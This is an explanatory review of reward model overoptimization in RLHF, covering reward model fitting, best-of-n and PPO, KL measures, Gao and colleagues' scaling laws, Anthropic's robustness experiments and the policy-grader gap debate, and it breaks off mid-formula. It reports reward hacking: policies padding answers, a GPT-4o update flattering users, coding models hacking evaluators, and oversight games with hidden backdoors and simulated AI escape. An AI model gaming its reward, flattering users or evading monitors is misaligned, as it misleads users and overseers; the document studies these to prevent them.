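# Reward model size versus policy size in reward overoptimization

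## How a policy is trained against a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Developers turned to this method because most people can pick the better of two summaries or replies, even though nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply.

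The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. Early in a training run, a higher score usually goes with better answers. Later, the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. To avoid it, a developer has to decide how large a reward model to build for a policy of a given size.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually built from a language model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took a model that could already summarize Reddit posts and added one output layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score. A model of this kind is called a scalar reward model. The team then trained it on human comparisons between summaries and released about 65,000 of the comparisons.

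The training objective comes from a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge picks A over B at A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is e raised to a score r, the probability depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

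Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs in the data. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 0.73. If the person did pick A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the update widens the gap a little. If the person picked B, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. Once the gap for a correctly ordered pair reaches 3, the loss is only 0.05 and the pair hardly changes the weights.

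Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and researchers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The loss also does not directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any in the comparison data, so the reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations.

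A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning, instead of as a score from an added output layer. A developer can get one without any preference training by prompting an existing model to compare two answers and name the better one. Lambert describes such judges as cheap to set up and common in training pipelines, though they tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward model benchmarks. Most experiments on overoptimization use scalar reward models.

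### Four ways to optimize against the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method and does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights. The policy generates an answer, and the reward model scores it. Another model, the value network, learns to predict this score while the answer is still incomplete. The update makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower. PPO limits how far one update can change the policy.

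Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) omits the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, for example 16, and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. It usually also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) turns the reward model's scores back into comparisons. The current policy generates two answers, and the one the reward model scores higher is the winner. Training with a Bradley-Terry loss then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with each measured against the starting policy.

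### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To compare a lightly optimized policy with a heavily optimized one, researchers need a measure of how much optimization has taken place. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y that π generates, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

The KL divergence between the trained and starting policies is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. At 1 nat, an answer from the trained policy is typically about 2.7 times as probable under that policy as under the starting one. At 10 nats, the factor is about 22,000.

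For best-of-n there is a formula, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. For answers from the starting policy, u is spread evenly over that interval, with density 1. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such draws. The chance that all n draws fall below a given u is uⁿ, so the rank of the answer that survives has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio between the new policy and the old one, which gives

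KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du.

The last integral equals −1/n, so KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 1,000 it is about 5.9 nats, and increasing n sixtyfold to 60,000 raises it only to about 10 nats.

The formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), and Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it too. The derivation above assumes that ranks vary continuously, which fails when the same answer appears twice among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues give the extreme case of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence then never exceeds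 log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close at moderate n for answers several sentences long, because they seldom repeat word for word, but it can be badly off for one-word answers.

KL divergence also serves as a restraint during training. Stiennon and colleagues did not give PPO the bare score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. They used

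R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. They gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

KL is a useful measure of optimization only when comparing policies produced by the same method. Stiennon and colleagues found that human raters judged best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward to be about equally good, even though the PPO policy had moved further in KL. A PPO policy and a best-of-n policy that are both at 10 nats have therefore not undergone the same amount of optimization.

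### Proxy reward, gold reward and the overoptimization curve

Overoptimization can start with a feature as simple as answer length. Suppose the longer answer in each comparison is usually better because it contains more of what the reader asked for. A reward model trained on those comparisons can predict many of the choices from length alone, and it will apply that rule to answers far longer than any in its training data. With n = 4, best-of-n mostly picks the more complete answer, which is a real improvement. With n = 1,000, the candidates include some padded answers, and these may get the top score. PPO can go further, since repeated updates can make answers longer than any the starting policy would have generated.

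Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this kind. They had people make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, their 6.7-billion-parameter (6.7B) reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a separate set of human raters. When the edit lengthened the summary, the rates in their appendix were nearly the same, at 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people.

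The same team also used PPO to train a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Under light optimization, people liked the summaries better. Under heavier optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and among the most heavily optimized policies, those with higher predicted preference were actually preferred less. The most heavily optimized policy from which the paper prints samples had a KL distance of 250 nats, which best-of-n sampling could not reach with any feasible n.

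Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the same course, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized policy also earns high scores on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures. Lambert's example from a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later, after the model began endorsing almost anything users told it. Part of its reward came from a reward model fitted to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests had preferred it to the previous version.

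Collecting human ratings at every stage of every run would be the best way to study overoptimization, but it costs too much. The differences in quality are small, so each point on a curve needs many ratings, and a study of model size needs many curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which set the pattern for later work, replaced the human raters with a 6B "gold" reward model that can score as many answers as needed. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. The policy is trained to raise the smaller model's score, called the proxy reward. The gold model's score, called the gold reward, stands for true quality and is never given to the policy.

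Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting, which substitutes a gold reward model for human judgment, leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Gold and proxy models from the same family may also share blind spots. If the gold model overrates long answers, padding will register as improvement. Anthropic used another design, which Lambert also describes. It split its human preference data in half, trained a 52B reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored the policy with both. This design needs no gold model, but both halves reflect any habits the raters shared, so the second reward model is poor at detecting a bias present in all the data.

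Either design produces a pair of curves, plotted against KL divergence or its square root. The curves start and rise together, but then the proxy curve keeps climbing while the gold curve flattens, peaks and, in many runs, turns down. Three measurements matter for what follows: the peak, where gold reward is highest; the onset, where exploitation of the reward model passes a level the researcher has set; and the depth, which is how far the exploitation finally goes. A change to the training setup can shift one of these without shifting the others.

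### Two sizes, chosen separately

The method allows the reward model to be larger than the policy, smaller, or the same size. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and the training algorithm works the same way whether that number came from a network of 100 million parameters or 100 billion. The same preference data can train reward models of several sizes. Stiennon and colleagues made their reward model the same size as the policy, but other developers have used different sizes.

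The choice of reward model size depends largely on compute and memory. The reward model has to score every answer the policy samples, so a training step with 500 prompts and 16 answers to each requires 8,000 scores, and best-of-1,000 sampling requires 1,000 scores to deliver a single answer. Its weights also take up memory alongside those of the policy, the copy of the starting policy that the KL penalty requires and, under PPO, the value network. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70B reward model take up 140 gigabytes, while those of a 7B model take up 14.

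A larger reward model can be better at detecting one kind of flaw and worse at detecting another, and a policy trained against it needs only one weakness to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues tested two sizes of reward model on summaries that they had deliberately spoiled. When they added "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary, the 1.3B model scored the clean version higher only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the 6.7B model. But when they compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice, the 1.3B model favoured the single title in 84.6% of cases and the 6.7B model in only 58.4%.

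Views differ on what determines how soon overoptimization begins and how far it goes. One view is that it depends on the reward model, and that a larger one, or one trained on more preference data, delays and reduces the decline whatever the policy's size. A competing view is that it depends on the capability gap, the difference in measured skill between the reward model and the policy, because a stronger policy can produce answers whose faults a weaker reward model misses. A third view is that size is a proxy for accuracy on the answers the policy is currently producing, so a larger reward model helps only to the extent that it ranks those answers better.

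## The view that the reward model sets the pace

A policy learns which answers are good from the reward model's scores alone. When training raises the score without improving the answers, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. On this view, a larger reward model, or one trained on more preference data, delays the decline in answer quality because it has fewer errors to exploit.

The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who varied reward model size and policy size separately. When they trained one policy against reward models of different sizes, the gold reward peaked later and higher with the larger ones. When they trained policies of two sizes against the same reward model, the peaks came at nearly the same KL divergence.

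### How the experiment worked

Every model in the study belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The researchers used the same setting as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with RLHF to follow instructions. The prompts covered a broad range of written tasks. The policy in most runs had 1.2B parameters and had already learned to imitate human-written answers. The 6B gold reward model came from the InstructGPT project.

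The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, and the researchers held out 10,000 of them to measure how well each proxy predicted the labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million (3M) to 3B parameters. The researchers left out two smaller models because they predicted the labels hardly better than chance and did not fit the trend.

To compare scores across reward models, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged 0. A gold reward above 0 therefore means an improvement on the starting policy. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1 and rescaled the proxies, because the training labels recorded only which answer had won, not by how much. They made these adjustments after the experiments, so the adjustments did not affect which answers best-of-n selected.

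The researchers then used each proxy as the reward for best-of-n sampling and for PPO. In the main PPO runs, they set the KL penalty to zero, so only PPO's limit on the size of each update slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point.

One example in the study's appendix shows optimization against a weak proxy with only 12M parameters. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n returns "A sponge", which scores 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 30 it returns an answer about stirring liquid, which scores 0.65 and −0.15. With n = 100 it returns a tornado, which scores 0.90 and −0.34. With n = 30,000 it returns a pothole, which scores 0.55 on the gold model, slightly above the sponge. Results for a single prompt vary irregularly like this, and the study's smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

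### Two laws for gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d = √KL. When a policy changes only a little, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. After trying several formulas, they settled on one for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, which starts at 0. The coefficient α sets how steeply the reward climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Each combination of method and reward model has its own fitted α and β.

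The peak of each curve is the point where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/2β, with a gold reward of R* = α²/4β.

For PPO the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. This gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of R* = βd*.

(The caption to the paper's plot of predicted peak rewards for best-of-n gives the expression α/2β, which is the position of the peak and not its height.)

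Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold reward of 1. Halving β to 0.125 moves the peak to d = 4, or 16 nats, and doubles the peak reward to 2. By the standard formula for best-of-n KL divergence, 4 nats corresponds to about 150 samples per prompt and 16 nats to about 24 million. With the better reward model, a developer using best-of-n would run out of compute long before reaching the peak.

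The position of the PPO peak is even more sensitive to β. If α is again 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 400 and raises the peak reward from 1.4 to 5.0. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why a modest improvement in the reward model could allow much more training.

Both laws also imply that changing the reward model stretches the curve without changing its shape. If x is the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance to the peak, the gold reward as a fraction of its peak value is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for PPO. Neither expression contains α or β. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost all of its gain, while PPO keeps about 61% of its peak gain. If the laws are right, a reward model that delays the peak also makes the later decline more gradual.

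The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The law then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This test is less demanding than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d, the square root of the KL divergence, grew by only about 30%. For PPO, the researchers fitted the law to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the complete curves when they chose the formula.

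Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the PPO law cannot be right at very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the problem, but that version extrapolated much worse. They had less success modeling the proxy reward. A straight line in d did not fit it well, although the plot looks nearly straight, and their formulas underestimated it at high KL.

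PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the values of d* for the two methods are not comparable. In PPO runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods look more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. PPO at first needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaks higher.

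### What a larger reward model changes

With the policy fixed at 1.2B parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. For best-of-n, both α and β followed an approximately logarithmic trend, so each tenfold increase in reward model parameters changed each coefficient by a roughly constant amount. β fell as the reward model grew. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model, and only β changed.

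The PPO result supports this view most directly. When α is constant, a larger reward model helps only by lowering β, which makes the peak higher and moves it later in optimization. Because the trend is smooth, a developer can also fit the coefficients on small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one before training it.

However, the logarithmic trend can hold only over a limited range. If β falls by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in size, it must eventually reach zero, and the laws would then predict no overoptimization. The choice of gold model also makes results for the largest proxies hard to interpret. The 3B proxy had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters, so shared errors are a particular concern. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic setting might not transfer to human preferences.

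Some evidence suggests that the trend is not limited to GPT-3. In a footnote, the researchers report visually similar results in WebGPT, an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions using web pages. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) provides an independent reproduction, using policies and proxies from Pythia, an open family of language models, and a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. With 46,000 comparisons, changing the proxy's size affected best-of-n much as it had in the original study. The best-of-n runs used incorrect labels for 25% of the comparisons, because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see with the number of samples the researchers could feasibly draw. The reproduction therefore supports the direction of the trend, but it does not show that clean labels would produce a decline at the same point.

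### How much the preference data matters

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They tested a 12M-parameter reward model for PPO, and every combination of reward model size and data size for best-of-n. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. But α and β did not change as regularly with data as with model size, and the researchers gave no formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later proposed one.

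Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned very little. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out data was 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for random guessing. To test whether the models needed more training steps, the researchers tried four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons. The loss fell only to 0.684, and the gold reward after optimization did not improve. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps but lowered the loss to 0.655 and led to a much better gold reward.

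Once past this threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster as the data grew. But they did not need much less data to reach it, which is surprising if larger models learn more from each example. In a footnote to the 2022 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup. In the version published in 2023, they mention only the possible artifact. The contradiction concerns the data threshold and does not affect the separate finding about policy size.

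The researchers also suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss, the loss on held-out comparisons, would be equally robust to optimization, even if one reached that loss through more parameters and the other through more data. If this were true, a developer could estimate how much optimization a reward model would withstand before training a policy against it. The researchers compared validation loss with the gold reward from best-of-1,000 sampling and called the result weak evidence. Best-of-1,000 is also a fairly mild test, since every candidate comes from the starting policy. A long PPO run can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write, and the validation loss contains little information about how the reward model scores those answers.

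### Larger policies against the same reward model

If a stronger policy were better at finding a reward model's errors, its gold reward should peak at a lower KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing a 1.2B policy and a 6B policy against the same 12M reward model, using best-of-n and PPO. They repeated the PPO comparison with a 3B reward model.

The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2B policy's. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which the researchers treated as a measure of how far the policy had exploited the reward model, was also nearly the same. The results with the 3B reward model were similar. In the first comparison, the larger policy had 500 times as many parameters as the reward model and the smaller had 100 times as many, yet this difference hardly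 affected where gold reward peaked.

When trained against the 12M reward model, the 6B policy had moved less far in KL than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. Since the two policies peaked at nearly the same KL, the larger one would have needed more steps to reach its peak.

The researchers' hypothesis treats RLHF as a form of Bayesian inference. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that training with a KL penalty is equivalent to updating a prior. The starting policy is the prior, and the ideal trained policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The reward model alone determines this factor. On this account, a larger policy is just a more accurate model of the human-written answers it first trained on, so it gives a better prior without optimizing harder against the reward model.

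The Bayesian account is consistent with the experimental result, but it does not explain why larger policies in general should produce no more fluent, convincing but wrong answers than smaller ones. The outcome of a Bayesian update depends on the prior as well as the reward, and a larger policy might assign more probability to such answers. If a weak reward model overrates them, the update would favour them.

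The test was also small. Gao and colleagues list the use of only two policy sizes as a limitation and say that a closer study might reveal trends they missed. In an online summary, the first author, who posts as leogao, describes the finding as "very preliminary evidence". The two policies differed in size by a factor of five, while the proxy reward models spanned a factor of 1,000. The larger policy was also the same size as the gold model. If it learned to write answers with faults that a 6B model could not detect, the gold reward would not have revealed those faults.

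*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) nonetheless cites the result to justify its choice of policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) later covered a wider range of policies in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, training four sizes from 0.6B to 8B parameters.

### What the KL penalty changes

If overoptimization depends mainly on the reward model, a KL penalty might only stop the policy earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues found this effect in a separate set of PPO runs that varied only the size of the penalty, with a policy and reward model of 1.2B parameters each.

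At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, but training without a penalty and stopping at that point would have given the same gold reward. In this setup, the penalty therefore did not help the policy get more real improvement from the reward model.

The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments. Asked why the penalty had this effect, leogao said he had no great answer. He guessed that runs with a stronger penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps lead to some more exploitation of the reward model.

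This result is less secure than the findings on reward model size. leogao reported that the researchers had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but not with some other hyperparameters (settings of the training algorithm). PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point even when the explicit penalty is zero. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and the researchers say they do not know why. Because the runs without a penalty still had this limit, the experiment does not show that restraints on the policy never help.

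### Selection on noise and failure outside the training data

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into four types, and Gao and colleagues used two of them to interpret α and β. They connected α with regressional Goodhart, in which optimization selects for random error in the measure, and β with extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks what it is supposed to measure.

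For regressional Goodhart, suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Among answers with a proxy reward of c, the average gold reward is

c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. Answers with a proxy reward of 2.5 then have an average gold reward of 2.0, because selecting for a high proxy reward also favors answers whose errors happen to be positive. Errors of this kind can make the gains smaller than expected but cannot make the answers worse, since the average gold reward still rises with the proxy reward.

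The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, so Gao and colleagues suggest that the difference between its slope and α indicates how much of the apparent gain comes from selection on noise. If the slope were 1.25 and α were 1, a fifth of the apparent gain would be noise. The measure is rough because the proxy reward did not follow a straight line closely.

The simple noise model cannot explain the decline in gold reward, so the researchers attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. With more optimization, the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's rules stop working. Their example is a reward model that continues to reward length after extra words have stopped helping. They reported seeing optimized policies give very long answers when a short one would have been better. They interpret the fall in β with reward model size as reward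 models gradually getting better at handling unfamiliar answers.

Under this interpretation, a larger reward model did little to make PPO's initial improvement steeper, since α was nearly constant across reward model sizes. It instead kept the score reliable further from the training data. The same reasoning led the researchers to predict that training a new reward model on fresh data partway through optimization would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

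The laws do not separate the two effects so neatly. In the PPO law, log d is zero at d = 1, so the predicted gold reward is α whatever β is. Below d = 1 the logarithm is negative, so a larger β raises the predicted reward. A coefficient that represented only failures far from the training data would have no such effect early in training. This is partly because the law is inaccurate near d = 0. But one commenter on the online summary objected more generally that there was no reason to expect the different Goodhart effects to be so easy to separate. leogao replied that some regressional Goodhart could be separated cleanly when the error met the assumptions of the simple model, and agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

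The other two types have less to do with α and β. In causal Goodhart, a feature such as length correlates with quality only because both have a common cause, such as how much information an answer contains. Adding length alone doesn't improve quality, and the effect on the gold curve would look much like selection on noise. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might fail for stronger ones.

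### Anthropic's robustness experiments

A few months before this study, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that larger reward models are more robust. They split Anthropic's human preference data in half instead of using a gold model. They trained a policy against a reward model from one half (the training reward model) and also scored its answers with test reward models from the other half. When the training reward model's score rises above the test score, the policy is probably exploiting errors that the test reward models do not share.

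They ran two sets of experiments, each with seven policy sizes from 13M to 52B parameters. In one set, every policy trained against the same 52B reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Gao and colleagues say the earlier work increased the policy and reward model together, but this is true only of the second set.

In all the runs, the training and test scores agreed at first and later diverged. In one example, they stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, and then the training reward model gave higher scores than the test reward model. Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become less reliable as the policy's score rises.

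When the policy and reward model grow together, the experiment cannot show which caused an improvement. Suppose a 52B policy trained against a 52B reward model shows less overoptimization than a 13M policy trained against a 13M reward model. The larger reward model may have fewer errors to exploit, or the larger policy may behave differently during training. The preference data could also contribute, because almost all the answers people compared came from 52B models, so answers from small policies were unfamiliar to every reward model from the beginning. Bai and colleagues blamed this mismatch for some of the instability they saw in small policies, and had to stop some runs early.

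The set with a fixed 52B reward model avoids this problem because only the policy changes. In plots of reward against √KL, the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel. Larger policies started with higher reward, but moving a given distance from the starting policy produced about the same gain at every size. This agrees with the finding that policy size has little effect on the pace of optimization, and it covers a much wider range than 1.2B to 6B. But it applies mainly to early training, when reward is still rising linearly with √KL. Bai and colleagues did not report whether the training and test scores diverged sooner for larger policies.

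Comparing the two sets at the same policy size isolates the effect of the reward model. Policies trained against smaller reward models of their own size eventually scored poorly on the 52B test reward model compared with those trained against a 52B reward model. This supports the view that a larger reward model is harder to exploit. But the test reward model was the same size as the one used to train the better-scoring policies, and the two may have shared errors, which would inflate those policies' scores.

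Bai and colleagues also based their conclusion on how well test reward models of different sizes told the policies apart. After 200,000 training samples, the larger test models gave a wider spread of scores to policies of different sizes. This shows that they were better at distinguishing strong policies from weak ones, which is a different ability from staying accurate when a policy is trained to raise their scores. The experiments also limited answers to 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words), so a policy could gain little by padding its answers, even though a bias toward longer answers is one of the easiest reward model errors to exploit.

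## The view that the gap between policy and grader sets the pace

On this view, a grader (a reward model or a judge) fails when the policy becomes good enough at producing answers whose faults the grader misses, so the point of failure depends on the policy as well as the grader. The same grader could therefore work well for a 1B policy but fail almost at once for a 100B policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, calls this the gap account and tests it by pairing several judges with two policies.

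The idea is central to scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may use each generation of models to grade the next during training. The grader would then usually be weaker than the policy, which is the worst arrangement if the gap sets the pace.

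### The argument step by step

A grader that stays frozen during training has a fixed set of errors. For any prompt, it scores some bad answers too highly, and training the policy does not change which ones.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, so a grader error does no harm if no sample triggers it. Suppose the grader overrates proofs that contain one subtle false step. A weak policy might write such a proof once in 100,000 attempts, or about once every 12 training steps at 8,000 samples per step, and the grader might catch its other mistakes. A stronger policy that writes such a proof once in 500 attempts would produce about 16 of them in the first step, and training would begin to reinforce them immediately.

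The same grader should therefore fail sooner as policies improve. A developer who wants to avoid this has to improve the grader along with the policy.

The argument depends on stronger models making mistakes that are harder to catch, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that they do. In the study, 15 language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model then checked the solutions of all 15. The checkers saw no reference answer; they reasoned in writing and judged each solution correct or incorrect. As the solvers got stronger, the checkers rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones.

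The same study gives less support to the proposed remedy. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but this relationship disappeared on easy problems, and on hard ones checking improved only past a certain level of ability. When the solver was strong, replacing a 7B checker with GPT-4o could help little. Zhou and colleagues also did not train any solver against a checker, so their results describe the undetected errors a policy makes at the start of training but don't show how quickly training would multiply them.

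### Larger agents and hand-written rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the policy's capability while keeping the reward fixed. They trained small reinforcement learning agents, not language models, in four simulated environments. The agents controlled automated cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid.

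For these environments, the researchers constructed nine flawed proxy rewards, each paired with a true reward that the agent never received. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to a relevant consideration, such as sharp acceleration, and others substituted a different measure for the one that mattered. The researchers then varied the width and depth of the agents' networks, which changed the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

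Larger agents generally earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size. The researchers call these sudden changes phase transitions.

One of them occurred where a side road joined a highway. The true reward favored short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge the automated cars into traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the side road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars made no progress on their commutes.

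Tests on small policies would have given little warning of this. The usual check, whether the proxy correlates with the true reward, would not have helped much in the other environments either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of the cases they examined, including cases where larger agents did worse.

They also increased capability by training for longer, letting agents act more precisely and giving them better information. Each change lowered the true reward in the environment where they tried it. These results did not always match those for network size. With one Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

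Some of the five failures are also more serious than others. In the insulin environment, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because they had chosen cost as the true reward, assuming a patient who could not easily afford treatment, but a richer patient might have preferred the larger network.

These results only partly apply to learned reward models. The proxies were mostly hand-written formulas, and a formula that ignores commute time ignores it in every situation. A reward model's errors are less uniform, and more preference data can remove some of them. A formula also has no skill level, so the experiments could not measure a gap between agent and grader. They show that a more capable policy can exploit a flaw that a weaker one does not, but they don't show how the grader's capability affects this, which is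 the other half of the gap argument.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. In its coding experiments, a 1.5B model finished training with a hack rate of only 0.08, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for 7B to 8B models from three families. The 1.5B model had also developed little ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. These experiments also varied the policy and not the grader.

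### Oversight as a contest between two ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put a measure of capability on both sides. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the adversary's is E_A, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400)).

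The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when the adversary is 400 points ahead. The formula depends only on the difference between the ratings, so it is a precise statement of the gap view.

However, the ratings in the formula measure skill at one particular game. To connect them to general ability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They modeled skill at a game as a line with a flat section at each end:

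E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) for general ability g between g₁ and g₂,

with E staying constant below g₁, where a model is too weak to play, and above g₂, where further ability no longer helps. The slope α is how many points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability. Overseers and adversaries have separate lines.

The researchers fitted these lines to four games between language models. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a checker looks for a deliberately hidden fault in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

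The fits do not support a simple rule about general ability. Suppose the overseer has general ability g, the adversary is Δ points ahead, and both are on the sloping parts of their lines. With slopes α_O and α_A, and intercepts b_O and b_A, the adversary's lead in the game is

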